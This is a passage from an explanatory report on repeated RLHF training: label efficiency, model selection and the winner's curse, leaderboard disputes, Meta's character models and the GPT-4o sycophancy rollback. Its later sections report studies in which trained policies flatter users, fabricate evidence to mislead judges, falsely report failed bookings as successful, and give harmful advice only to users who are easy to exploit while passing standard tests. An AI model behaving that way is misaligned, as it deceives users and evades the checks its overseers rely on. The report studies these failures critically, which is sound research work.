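where ε is a small positive number. A positive result makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Each pair enters training twice, once in each order. If p is 0.7 and ε is zero, the better response gets +0.2 and the worse one −0.2. With an ε of 0.05, they get +0.25 and −0.15, so the update favours raising good responses over lowering bad ones. A separate penalty keeps the policy close to a moving average of its own recent weights.

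Asghari and colleagues show that the extra term works but do not explain why. It may help because lowering a bad response's probability does not determine what the policy will write instead, and the replacement may be worse. That can't be the whole explanation, because a constant added to every update cancels out on average if the responses are random samples from the current policy. However, the continuous methods also train on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses, and the constant does not cancel out for those.

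The reward model was important too. When Asghari and colleagues updated the policy directly from the choices, without a reward model, it did somewhat better than one-shot training but was not competitive with their main continuous method.

The last method selects pairs of responses by uncertainty. The policy writes 16 responses to a prompt, which make 120 possible pairs. On top of a shared language model, the reward model has an ensemble of 100 small prediction networks, which add well under 5% to its size. Each network predicts which response the judge will prefer, and the method sends the judge the pair with the largest variance in those predictions.

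The variance of the ensemble's predictions separates a lack of knowledge from a true tie. If half the members predict a 90% chance that the first response is preferred and half predict 10%, the average is 50% and the variance is 0.16. If every member predicts 50%, the average is the same but the variance is zero. A label would give the reward model much more information in the first case.

For a prompt to classify a comment about water-rich foods as positive or negative, the lowest-variance pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral." Choosing responses at random could easily waste a label on the first pair.

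One-shot training improved with more labels, but the other three methods did much better. Continuous training with selected pairs did best. The main measured result is that it needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match one-shot training on 200,000.

The batched method first retrained after 25,600 labels, so at 20,000 labels it had not yet produced a second version. The comparison therefore does not show that retraining every 64 labels is ten times as efficient as retraining in batches. Batches of 5,000 might have captured some of the same advantage, but the experiment included only one batch size. Asghari and colleagues write that shorter intervals bring larger gains. Their results fit that claim, but the experiment did not test it directly.

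The cleanest evidence about retraining comes from comparing the one-shot and batched methods, which used the same update rules and number of labels but differed in whether the judge labeled responses from newer policies. Anthropic's controlled experiment did not count some of the labels needed to produce its newer responses, but this comparison counted them all. Splitting a fixed number of labels into rounds therefore helped, at least with a simulated judge.

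The continuous method differed from the batched method in more than its schedule. It sampled 16 responses per prompt, trained the policy on the best and worst of them, and added the term that prevents collapse. After each set of 64 labels, it also updated the policy on 64 more prompts that the judge never saw. In total, it trained the policy on four times as many ordered pairs per label as the batched method did, which may explain some of its advantage.

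The two continuous methods are more alike, so the difference in their results mainly measures the benefit of choosing pairs by uncertainty. Their reward models also differed slightly in design, but the researchers found that a similar design did not help the other methods.

**The thousandfold projection.** Asghari and colleagues also predict that their best method could match one billion one-shot labels with one million of its own. They fitted each curve with

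$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where w is the win rate after n labels and a and b are constants. The constant a is the number of labels at which the win rate is 50%, and b controls how quickly losses become rarer after that. Setting the two curves equal shows that the saving grows as a power of n whenever the new method has a larger b. If the saving is exactly 10 times at 20,000 labels and 1,000 times at one million, the new method's b must be about 2.2 times as large.

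The tenfold saving was measured, but the thousandfold saving is a prediction that extends the one-shot curve to 5,000 times as many labels as the experiment used. The formula also assumes that both methods eventually approach a 100% win rate. If one-shot training levels off lower, no number of labels would let it catch up. If the continuous method levels off first, the saving could be much smaller.

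Both figures also depend on the simulated judge, which supplied the labels and measured the results. A policy that learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would appear to improve.

### How much comes from choosing better pairs?

The method of selecting pairs grew out of *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), which tested several ways of choosing them. A small Gemini model wrote 100 responses to each prompt. The researchers kept this model fixed and updated the reward model after every 32 simulated labels. They measured progress by having the reward model pick the best of 100 responses to new prompts.

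Choosing the pair with the most uncertain outcome worked very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, which picks two members of the ensemble at random and sends the judge the response each one scores highest. Both responses therefore have some chance of being the best. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels to match the performance that random pairs reached with 30,000 labels.

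Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that the uncertainty method uses labels to resolve any uncertainty, even when the answer doesn't matter. For example, it may have raters judge which of two bad responses is worse. Asghari and colleagues nevertheless used the uncertainty method and do not report trying double Thompson sampling. This weakness may matter less when the policy is also learning, since bad responses should become rarer.

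It may also be possible to use far fewer preference pairs without selecting them by uncertainty. *LIONs* (2024) started with a policy trained by DPO on 10,000 existing pairs, then trained it for one more iteration on 10,000 pairs of its own responses. On a chat test, the new policy did about as well with these 20,000 pairs as a policy trained by DPO on 100,000 existing pairs. This roughly fivefold reduction did not extend to tests of knowledge and core abilities. The count of 20,000 also excludes any human labels used to train the reward model that judged the new pairs.

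The theoretical paper *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* argues that even with frequent updates, the number of labels that all earlier online methods need grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The problem is worst when preferences are very one-sided, as with questions that have a correct answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the better response has a 99.3% chance of winning when the reward gap is 5 and a 99.8% chance when it is 6. Almost every label is the same in both cases, so it takes a great many labels to tell the gaps apart. The paper proposes an exploration method for which the number of labels needed grows only polynomially.

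### How rarely can the policy refresh its own responses?

A developer who collects human preference data in batches decides separately how often people label new responses and how often the policy generates new responses for a reward model to score. The policy can generate new responses thousands of times between human batches.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the second decision in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with DPO, using one copy to generate responses and another to learn from them. After a set number of training steps, they updated the generating copy to match the learning one. An automatic checker judged mathematics answers, and a frozen reward model scored answers to ordinary chat requests.

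| Generating copy updated | Accuracy on Math500 | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9% | Training unstable |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Every 5 steps | – | 78.7% |
| Every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |

The starting model scored 47.4% on the mathematics test and 27.3% on the chat test. For mathematics, updating every 100 steps worked as well as updating every step, with differences within the margin of error. For chat, updating every 10 steps kept about 95% of the advantage that updating every step had over never updating. Tang and colleagues had found a similar result in their shuffling experiment, where slightly old responses did no harm.

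Less frequent updates let one copy of the model write responses to many prompts in parallel while another copy trains. This matters most for large models that are expensive to run.

The chat intervals were very short by the standards of human labelling. It took 32 steps to cover the 1,000 training prompts, so 10 steps used only about 310. A batch of 25,600 labels, as in the Google DeepMind experiment, would be equivalent to more than 800 steps. In the chat experiment, even 100 steps were too many with the researchers' settings.

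The source of the judgements also never changed. The mathematics checker could not become outdated, and nobody retrained the chat reward model. The results therefore show how often a policy should generate new responses for a fixed judge, but not how often people should correct that judge. In the chat experiment, responses tended to grow longer, probably because the reward model favoured long answers, and the researchers adjusted for length when choosing checkpoints.

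### What would human labelers change?

Asghari and colleagues used a simulated judge that answers immediately, but human labellers would add delays. At 64 labels per update, 20,000 labels require about 313 updates. If each batch took 30 minutes to come back, as in OpenAI's early system, the waiting alone would take six and a half days of round-the-clock labelling. For 200,000 labels, it would take 65 days. With weekly deliveries, which are common among vendors, 313 updates would take six years.

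A developer could avoid most of the waiting by training on labels that arrive late. Lanchantin and colleagues' results suggest that a short delay does little harm, but their experiments did not include delayed human labels. The developer would still need a labelling service that works quickly and at all hours, and such rapid labelling caused Ziegler and colleagues' quality problems.

People's standards can also change during a project, while the simulated judge's stay the same. In an early version of OpenAI's project, labelers rated responses from 1 to 10, and their scores drifted as they got used to the changing policy. Comparisons reduce this problem but do not eliminate it. A continuous system would need to repeat the same comparisons throughout the run, as Stiennon and colleagues did in most of their batches, and stop training if the answers began to shift.

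Selecting pairs by uncertainty could make labelling both more useful and more tiring. People would see fewer pairs like "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", where their choices would be close to random, and more pairs that take effort to judge. In one of Asghari and colleagues' examples, both responses correctly explained the purpose of a 1933 order on gold but gave substantially different reasons. The simulated judge compares such answers as quickly as any others, but a person has to read the article and check both arguments. Labelling a tenth as many pairs would therefore take people more than a tenth of the time.

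## How is the next version chosen from the candidates?

Developers usually narrow down the candidates with cheap automatic tests, then use human comparisons or a live experiment to choose among the rest. The winner's score tends to overstate its quality, partly because of luck. A second test on new prompts corrects for luck, but not for any part of the lead that may come from a flaw the judge shares with the reward model. Meta and OpenAI have each described releasing a version that scored well on important tests and then disappointed.

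### What do the tests cost?

A round usually produces more than one policy. A developer who tries five settings, runs each with two random seeds and saves four checkpoints per run has 40 candidates. Measuring each candidate's win rate on 625 prompts takes 25,000 comparisons. At the prices Lambert reports, that would cost at least $25,000 with human judges and less than $250 with an AI judge, so humans usually judge only the finalists.

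| Test | Typical speed | Independence from training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model score | Minutes to hours | Lowest, because training raised this score |
| AI judge | Hours | Partial, because it may share the reward model's tastes, such as a liking for long answers |
| Human comparison | Days to weeks | Higher, though people can miss the same errors as the labelers did |
| Live experiment | A week or more | High, unless users' reactions also supplied the reward |

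Meta used all of these for Llama 2 except a live experiment, which needs a working product with many users.

### The winner's curse

Suppose ten candidates are all as good as the current version, so each has a true win rate of 50% against it. A win rate measured on 625 prompts has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so some candidates will score above 50% by luck. The developer picks the candidate with the highest score, which is therefore likely to be an overestimate, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. If the errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors too high, so the chosen candidate appears to beat the current version about 53% of the time.

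| Equally good candidates | Average error of the best, in standard errors | Apparent win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 52.1% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 53.1% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 53.5% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 54.5% |

Using four times as many prompts would halve these errors. An ordinary significance test does not prevent them, because a test that wrongly passes 5% of equal candidates will pass at least one in a group of ten about 40% of the time.

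Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. If their true win rates have a standard deviation of s and each measurement has a standard error of e, the real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

With s = 1 point and e = 2 points, the best of ten candidates scores 3.4 points above the average candidate, but only 0.7 points of that lead reflect better quality. The highest scorer is still the best choice among the ten. However, its score overstates its quality, which matters most when deciding whether it should replace the current version.

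Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much selection inflates scores when models rewrite their own instructions. In each generation, a model proposed four rewrites, and the system kept the best one if it scored higher than the current instructions. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of proposals were real improvements, depending on the setting. When the system chose with 16 test questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on questions not used for selection. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points. These loops changed instructions rather than weights, but the same statistics apply to choosing a checkpoint.

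The simplest correction is to retest the winner and the current version on new prompts. Because those prompts played no part in choosing the winner, the errors in its score on them average out to zero. Hu and Tang found that 64 unused questions removed the average bias, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not reliably produce better final instructions.

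If the developer keeps using the old prompts, any luck that raised the winner's score carries over into the next round. If that score is 3 points too high, an equally good challenger will look about 3 points worse, unless the same luck helps it on those prompts. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, propose using this effect as a safeguard. Developers normally discard the old scores before checking an update, which can reduce the number of paired measurements a given budget allows by up to half. Keeping them makes it harder for a worse model to pass. In tests on 224 groups of models, their method blocked harmful updates and still accepted helpful ones.

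A safeguard against bad updates can still be a biased measure of progress. Hu and Tang point out that a developer who reuses test questions may keep a version that won partly by luck.

### What can't new prompts correct?

New prompts help only with errors that change from one set of prompts to another. Suppose the ten candidates' true win rates have a standard deviation of 1 point. The judge prefers long answers, as the reward model did, and differences in length add a spread of 2 points. Sampling error adds another 2. The scores then have a standard deviation of

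$$\sqrt{1^2+2^2+2^2}=3$$

and the best of ten leads the average candidate by about 4.6 points. About 0.5 points of that lead come from better responses, 2 from the judge's bias and 2 from luck.

A second test with the same judge and new prompts removes the effect of luck and leaves a lead of about 2.6 points. Only a fifth of that lead is real improvement, although the second test appears to confirm all of it. Using unlimited prompts to choose among the ten candidates would raise the real gain only from 0.5 to 0.7 points. The developer could get the same benefit by keeping the original 625 prompts and using a judge with no preference for length.

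### Private variants on a public leaderboard

A dispute over the public leaderboard run by Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) shows how hard it can be to separate luck from real differences. Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model to people's votes between anonymous models and reports ratings on an Elo-like scale. Developers can also test unreleased models there under code names.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that a developer who tests many variants and publishes only the best gets an inflated rating. Between January and March 2025, they found 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. They identified the anonymous models partly by prompting them to name their developer.

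To test this, they submitted the same 8-billion-parameter model twice. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it does not answer the objection, because a developer who can hide the lower score benefits from noise.

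The two sides also disagreed about how much luck could raise the top score. A rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6.3 points. Singh and colleagues estimated that the highest-rated of 50 identical variants would score 17.7 points too high, while LMArena estimated about 11. Singh and colleagues used an approximation that overestimates the effect. Their standard error and the exact value from the table above give about 14 points, equivalent to a win rate of 52% against an equal opponent.

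The larger figures in the paper come from variants that really differ. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 50 will score about 47 points above average. About 43 of those points reflect real differences in how much voters like the models, and the other 4 are luck. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. It also argued that helping developers find their best model is a proper use of the site.

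That argument is reasonable if votes measure what the developer and the public care about, and if the tested model is the one people can use. Neither condition always holds. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta had customised the version of Llama 4 Maverick on its leaderboard for human preference. LMArena then added the publicly released version separately and said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

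Private tests also give developers examples of the prompts that voters write. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, stayed at about 66%. LMArena noted that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so this experiment does not measure the effect on real votes.

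In May 2025, LMArena adopted a rule that if a developer tests more than ten variants in parallel, the released model's score is provisional until that model receives 2,000 new votes. Arena's 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows several private variants, but it marks the score of any model first tested anonymously as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. New votes remove the luck involved in picking the highest-scoring variant, but they can't correct for features that please voters without making the answers better.

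### Meta's fifteen versions

Nie and colleagues record in unusual detail how test results compare with users' behaviour in CharacterFlywheel, Meta's project to improve its AI characters. They describe seven versions from before the public launch in July 2024 and eight that Meta deployed afterwards, about one a month.

Each cycle began with conversations from the latest version. Meta filtered them for privacy and safety, dropped near-duplicate prompts, and limited each character to 3% of the sample. Annotators compared responses, rewrote bad ones, and marked false refusals and stock phrases. Meta then retrained the reward models and trained the next policy with SFT, a little DPO and reinforcement learning.

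For reinforcement learning, Meta used prompts from recent conversations because they produced larger gains than older ones. To find difficult prompts, it chose those on which the reward-model scores of several responses varied most. Choosing prompts with the lowest average scores had not worked, because long conversations scored lower whatever their difficulty, and role-play and romantic chats became four times too common.

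Meta trained two kinds of reward model on human preferences. A pointwise model scored each response separately and supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. A pairwise model compared two responses and predicted which one people would prefer. Meta calculated win rates with both, hoping the pairwise model would help detect policies that had exploited the pointwise one. However, both started from the same Llama model and were trained on the same preference data, so they could easily make the same mistakes.

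The quality of the test labels also mattered. In one experiment by Nie and colleagues, noisy labels hid most of a pointwise reward model's improvement from training. Three annotators judged every pair. Against one randomly chosen label per pair, the model's accuracy appeared to rise only from 59.0% to 60.2%. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, it rose from 66.8% to 71.0%.

Candidates were also tested on standard benchmarks and for unwanted behaviours, such as preachiness, excessive length and false refusals. Before the launch, people compared each version with the previous one in conversation. After every turn, the system continued the conversation with one of the two responses, chosen at random regardless of which one the annotator preferred, so that neither model gained an advantage by shaping the conversation.

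People preferred each new version to its predecessor by small margins, with win rates between 50.2% and 52.5%. The reward model's win rates were higher in all six comparisons, at 53.6% to 57.6%. Some of this gap would appear even with a perfect reward model, because a reward model counts any difference in score as a full win, while people disagree when two responses are close in quality. The human margins were also hard to measure, since distinguishing a 50.2% win rate from a tie takes about 240,000 comparisons.

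Once the product had users, Meta could run A/B tests, in which it randomly gave some users the new version and others the current one. Each group typically received 10% of traffic, and Meta measured the results over seven days. The table gives the changes in engagement breadth (regularity of use) and depth (amount of use per active user).

| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Reward-model win rate, user prompts | Reward-model win rate, internal prompts |
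|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight versions as gains, all except V12. V8's breadth fell slightly, but neither of its changes on the two measures was clearly different from zero. V11 and V14 gained far more than the margins of error on both measures.

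Some of these gains came from adding pictures rather than from better use of preference data. V9 let users request pictures, and V10 let characters decide when to send them. Nie and colleagues attribute V9's entire gain, a 1.7% rise in breadth, to pictures, and say pictures were also the main reason for V10's gain.

### What went wrong with V12?

Among deployed versions, V12 had the highest reward-model win rate on user prompts, yet users did not engage with it more. Engagement depth fell by 2.9%, with a margin of error of 2.7 points, and breadth hardly changed. On prompts from Meta's internal testing, V12's reward-model win rate against the previous version was only 43.7%.

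Nie and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had trained V12 to produce responses that the reward model scored unreliably. The pairwise model also chose V12 on user prompts, 66.8% of the time, so it did not expose the problem. Changing the prompts made more difference here than changing the judge's design.

After this failure, Meta set a rule that a new version's reward-model win rate should stay below 65%, and ideally be about 60%. It also treated a large gap between user and internal prompts as a warning. Limiting the win rate works somewhat like limiting KL divergence, because a version that scores higher than its predecessor too often under the reward model has probably moved far from the responses that people compared.

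The evidence for the 65% limit is weak. It comes from one failure among eight versions, and the two versions with the largest gains in breadth both exceeded it. V11 had a win rate of 66.5% on user prompts, and V14 had 68.1%. Nie and colleagues write that V13 to V15 kept to the limit, but the figures in their appendix show that V14 did not, so a company applying the rule strictly would have rejected it.

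The gap between the two sets of prompts fits the results better. It was 27 points for V12, and the next largest was 11 points, for V14. But anyone looking for a rule that picks out the one failure among eight results will probably find one, so this rule also needs testing on later versions.

### Is engagement the right target?

Engagement is a useful test because it comes from the people who use the product. Random assignment separates the effect of a new version from those of advertising or holidays. The reward model also has no direct influence on the result, which is why Meta's live test could reveal what two reward models had missed on user prompts.

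Depth can still mislead, because it counts only people who use the product and so can fall when a new version attracts casual users. If 50 people send 20 messages each and a better version brings in 10 more who send 5 each, the average drops from 20 messages to 17.5, even though nobody uses the product less. This probably does not explain V12's result, because breadth barely changed.

A more basic problem is that people may use a product more without benefiting from it. A character could hold someone's attention by being interesting, by flattering them, or by making it awkward to leave. A seven-day test cannot distinguish these reasons, and it ends before most long-term effects would appear. None of the tests Nie and colleagues list measures whether heavier use was good for people.

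A model can become more engaging without improving at everything. V7 scored 50.5% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 66.6% on MBPP, a programming test, while Meta's ordinary chat version of the same Llama model scored 68.0% and 86.0%. Meta accepted the lower scores because it had built the characters for social chat. Some other qualities improved along with engagement. For example, violations of a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in V2 to 5.8% in V8.

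Meta was more cautious about using users' reactions as a reward. It trained models to predict whether a user would continue a conversation or give a response a thumbs-up. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, so a policy trained to earn them could learn to flatter. After V12, Meta used these predictions only to help rank responses for rejection sampling fine-tuning.

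### The GPT-4o update that users liked

OpenAI had meanwhile run into this problem with ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, much more sycophantic, or inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

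The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI had also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It initially assessed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The harm may have depended on the combination, so testing each change separately could have missed it.

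Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of abilities and behaviour, safety tests, hands-on trials by experienced staff, and an A/B test with a small number of users. The automated results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. But none of these tests measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well.

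The test with users was a weaker check on the reward model than it should have been, because users' approval was part of both the training and the test. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and patterns of use. If people tend to approve of flattery, a policy trained partly on their ratings will flatter more and do better in the test. Testing with more users would have measured this bias more precisely but not removed it, as with the judge that liked long answers.

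The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a New York Times investigation into the release. It reports that a candidate called "HH" won the A/B tests because users came back more often, and that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had warned that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI, by contrast, says that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. In both accounts, the company put users' response ahead of its own testers' doubts.

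*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) also reports that OpenAI's leaders received puzzling emails in March from people who described incredible conversations with a chatbot that seemed to understand them as no person did. The emails came before the April update, so the earlier version may already have had some of the same tendencies. An A/B test measures the difference between two versions, so it can miss a fault that both have.

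Small tests are also poor at finding rare harms. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A problem that seriously affects one user in 100,000 would affect 5,000 people a week, but a test with 100,000 users would include only about one of them. That person might raise the engagement figures by using the product more.

### What should block a release?

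After the failure, OpenAI decided that behaviour problems, including sycophancy, deception and unreliability, could block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It began adding tests for sycophancy, promised to give more weight to hands-on trials, and planned an optional early-testing phase for some updates. In its first statement, it had blamed the failure on too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

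Under the new process, a candidate that shows a serious fault on certain tests is rejected even if its average on other tests is high. This helps because averages can hide faults that appear on few prompts, as Meta found with Llama 2's refusals. A test is also less likely to share the reward model's bias if its designers start from the specific fault they want to catch. For sycophancy, they could give the model a user's mistaken claim and check whether it agrees.

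Vetoes also reject some good candidates. If a developer runs 20 independent checks and each wrongly rejects 5% of good candidates, only 36% of good candidates will pass them all. The developer then has to rerun failed checks on new prompts or set more lenient limits. With 40 candidates and lenient limits, some bad ones will pass by luck, so the developer should repeat the most important checks on the finalist, using prompts that weren't used to choose it.

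OpenAI concluded that, even with testing, it would discover some problems only after release. It could limit the damage in this case because it controlled the product and still had the previous version. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that the new version was not behaving as intended, and that night they changed its system prompt to reduce the sycophancy. They began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later. A company that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw a version this way, because other people already have copies.

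## Which problems persist or grow over many rounds?

New labels correct the reward model's mistakes about what judges prefer, but not the judges' own mistakes. If judges tend to approve of confident wrong answers, the reward model learns that preference more accurately with each batch. Over the rounds, answers can also drift further towards any style that judges slightly favour and become more alike. One-shot RLHF has all three problems, and repetition makes them worse mainly when a new round builds on the last round's policy or on text generated by that policy.

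### When judges prefer the wrong answer

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, one correct but cautious and the other confident but wrong. Judges prefer the wrong one 60% of the time. A reward model that predicts this rate exactly will score the wrong answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points. If the SFT model writes each answer half the time, the policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty, with a KL coefficient of 0.4, writes the wrong one 73% of the time.

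What happens next depends on where each round starts:

| Round | Wrong answers, restarting from the SFT model | Wrong answers, continuing from the last policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% |
| 3 | 73% | 95% |
| 4 | 73% | 98% |

A restarted policy is no better or worse than a one-shot policy here, even after four rounds of fresh labels. A continued policy gets worse because each round pushes it in the same direction again, with the KL penalty measured from a new starting point.

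Combining more judgements reduces random errors but reinforces errors that the judges share, so extra labels make the wrong answer more likely to win on this pair. The correct answer would still win a majority of nine labels 27% of the time by luck, but a majority of 99 labels only about 2% of the time. Asking three people to judge each pair does not help either. Their majority picks the wrong answer 65% of the time, and if the developer keeps only unanimous judgements, 77% of those are wrong.

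Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result, assuming unlimited labels and exact training. When a user holds a false belief, weak training makes the policy agree with the user more often if the reward model scores agreeing answers higher on average than correcting ones. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between the two averages equals the average log-odds that judges choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one.

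Because the gap averages log-odds, a few one-sided comparisons can outweigh many mild ones. Suppose judges prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time on nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time on the tenth. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative (−0.09), so weak training would reduce agreement.

To measure how common the problem is, the researchers wrote prompts based on factual questions in which the user either suggests a wrong answer or makes an unjustified challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, sycophantic answers became more common under best-of-N sampling as N grew, and on the others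 they became less common. The test does not show how much of the bias came from human judges, since a reward model may also score a false answer highly because it has not learned the fact.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when people judge answers to their own prompts, because a person who writes a misconception into a prompt may reward an answer that repeats it. Anthropic's crowdworkers judged answers to their own messages, so its data may have had this problem.

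### Do policies learn to mislead their judges?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether people become worse at judging a policy's outputs after the policy is trained with RLHF. They used PPO to train two 7-billion-parameter models. One answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs.

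Thirty-five people then judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges could see the passage or run their own tests, and they earned more for correct decisions. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Share of wrong answers accepted |
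|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a later theoretical paper, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. After RLHF, the reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. One program passed all four tests that its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set.

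The experiment used a single PPO run, so it does not measure what happens over several rounds. But after RLHF, the judges in the first row were wrong more often than they were right, so training the next reward model on their labels could have made it worse.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute this evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the code and found that the reading model received only a short opening piece of each passage. In about 86% to 88% of examples, that piece did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

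Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward model, but gave both models the full text, used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings. They found that the input limit also cut off about a third of the problems in the programming task.

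A longer version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that cutting long texts is common in practice, and that people with little time cannot check a long article either. The second point reasonably describes some labelling work, but the judges in their own study had the passage, so the reward models had less information than the judges they stood in for.

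The critique does not cast doubt on the measured human errors, but it greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF causes them. The original experiment is better evidence about a narrower case, in which nothing in the training signal can distinguish a correct answer from a persuasive one. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness in another test, correctness improved and the models misled people far less.

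### Manipulation aimed at susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeated the loop with simulated users. In each round, the latest policy held conversations, a second model gave them a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers retrained the policy with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO). KTO is a relative of DPO that learns from single responses marked good or bad instead of from pairs.

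The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had safety training and behaved well in most of the tests. Within a few rounds it was encouraging users to take drugs or steal when they wanted approval for doing so. In a booking task where the booking tool always failed, it told users their bookings had succeeded. The behaviour became more extreme as training continued.

In the most important test, only 2% of users would reward harmful advice. The policy learned to recognise these users from details in the conversation and gave them harmful advice, while treating the other 98% properly. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the trained policy and the starting model.

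Two remedies worked only partly. The researchers mixed ordinary safety data into every round, but harmful behaviour remained common even when that data made up 75% of the total. The safety data also improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which made the problem harder to see. The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the lies, but the policy began to talk users out of booking instead.

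The researchers designed the susceptible users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment does not show how common such users are. It also did not compare repeated rounds with a single round of the same amount of training. Repetition probably matters, though, because each round makes the rewarded responses more common in the next batch. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 showed that real users' approval can also reward flattery.

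Paid annotators are harder to target because the policy usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. However, Williams and colleagues point out that annotators who chat with the model, as Anthropic's did, may reveal something about themselves.

### How can developers improve the judgements?

One remedy is to let judges see what happens after the user follows the advice. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) tested this with chatbots that recommended products, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, users could not see all the features of three products and had to ask the chatbot. A purchase that lacked the required feature scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on its price.

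When a simulated judge rated conversations immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the true score fell below zero, meaning that users would on average have done better to buy nothing. One trained chatbot falsely told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution. When the judge saw a simulated outcome before rating, both satisfaction and the true score rose. This method also improved both in an online study with people.

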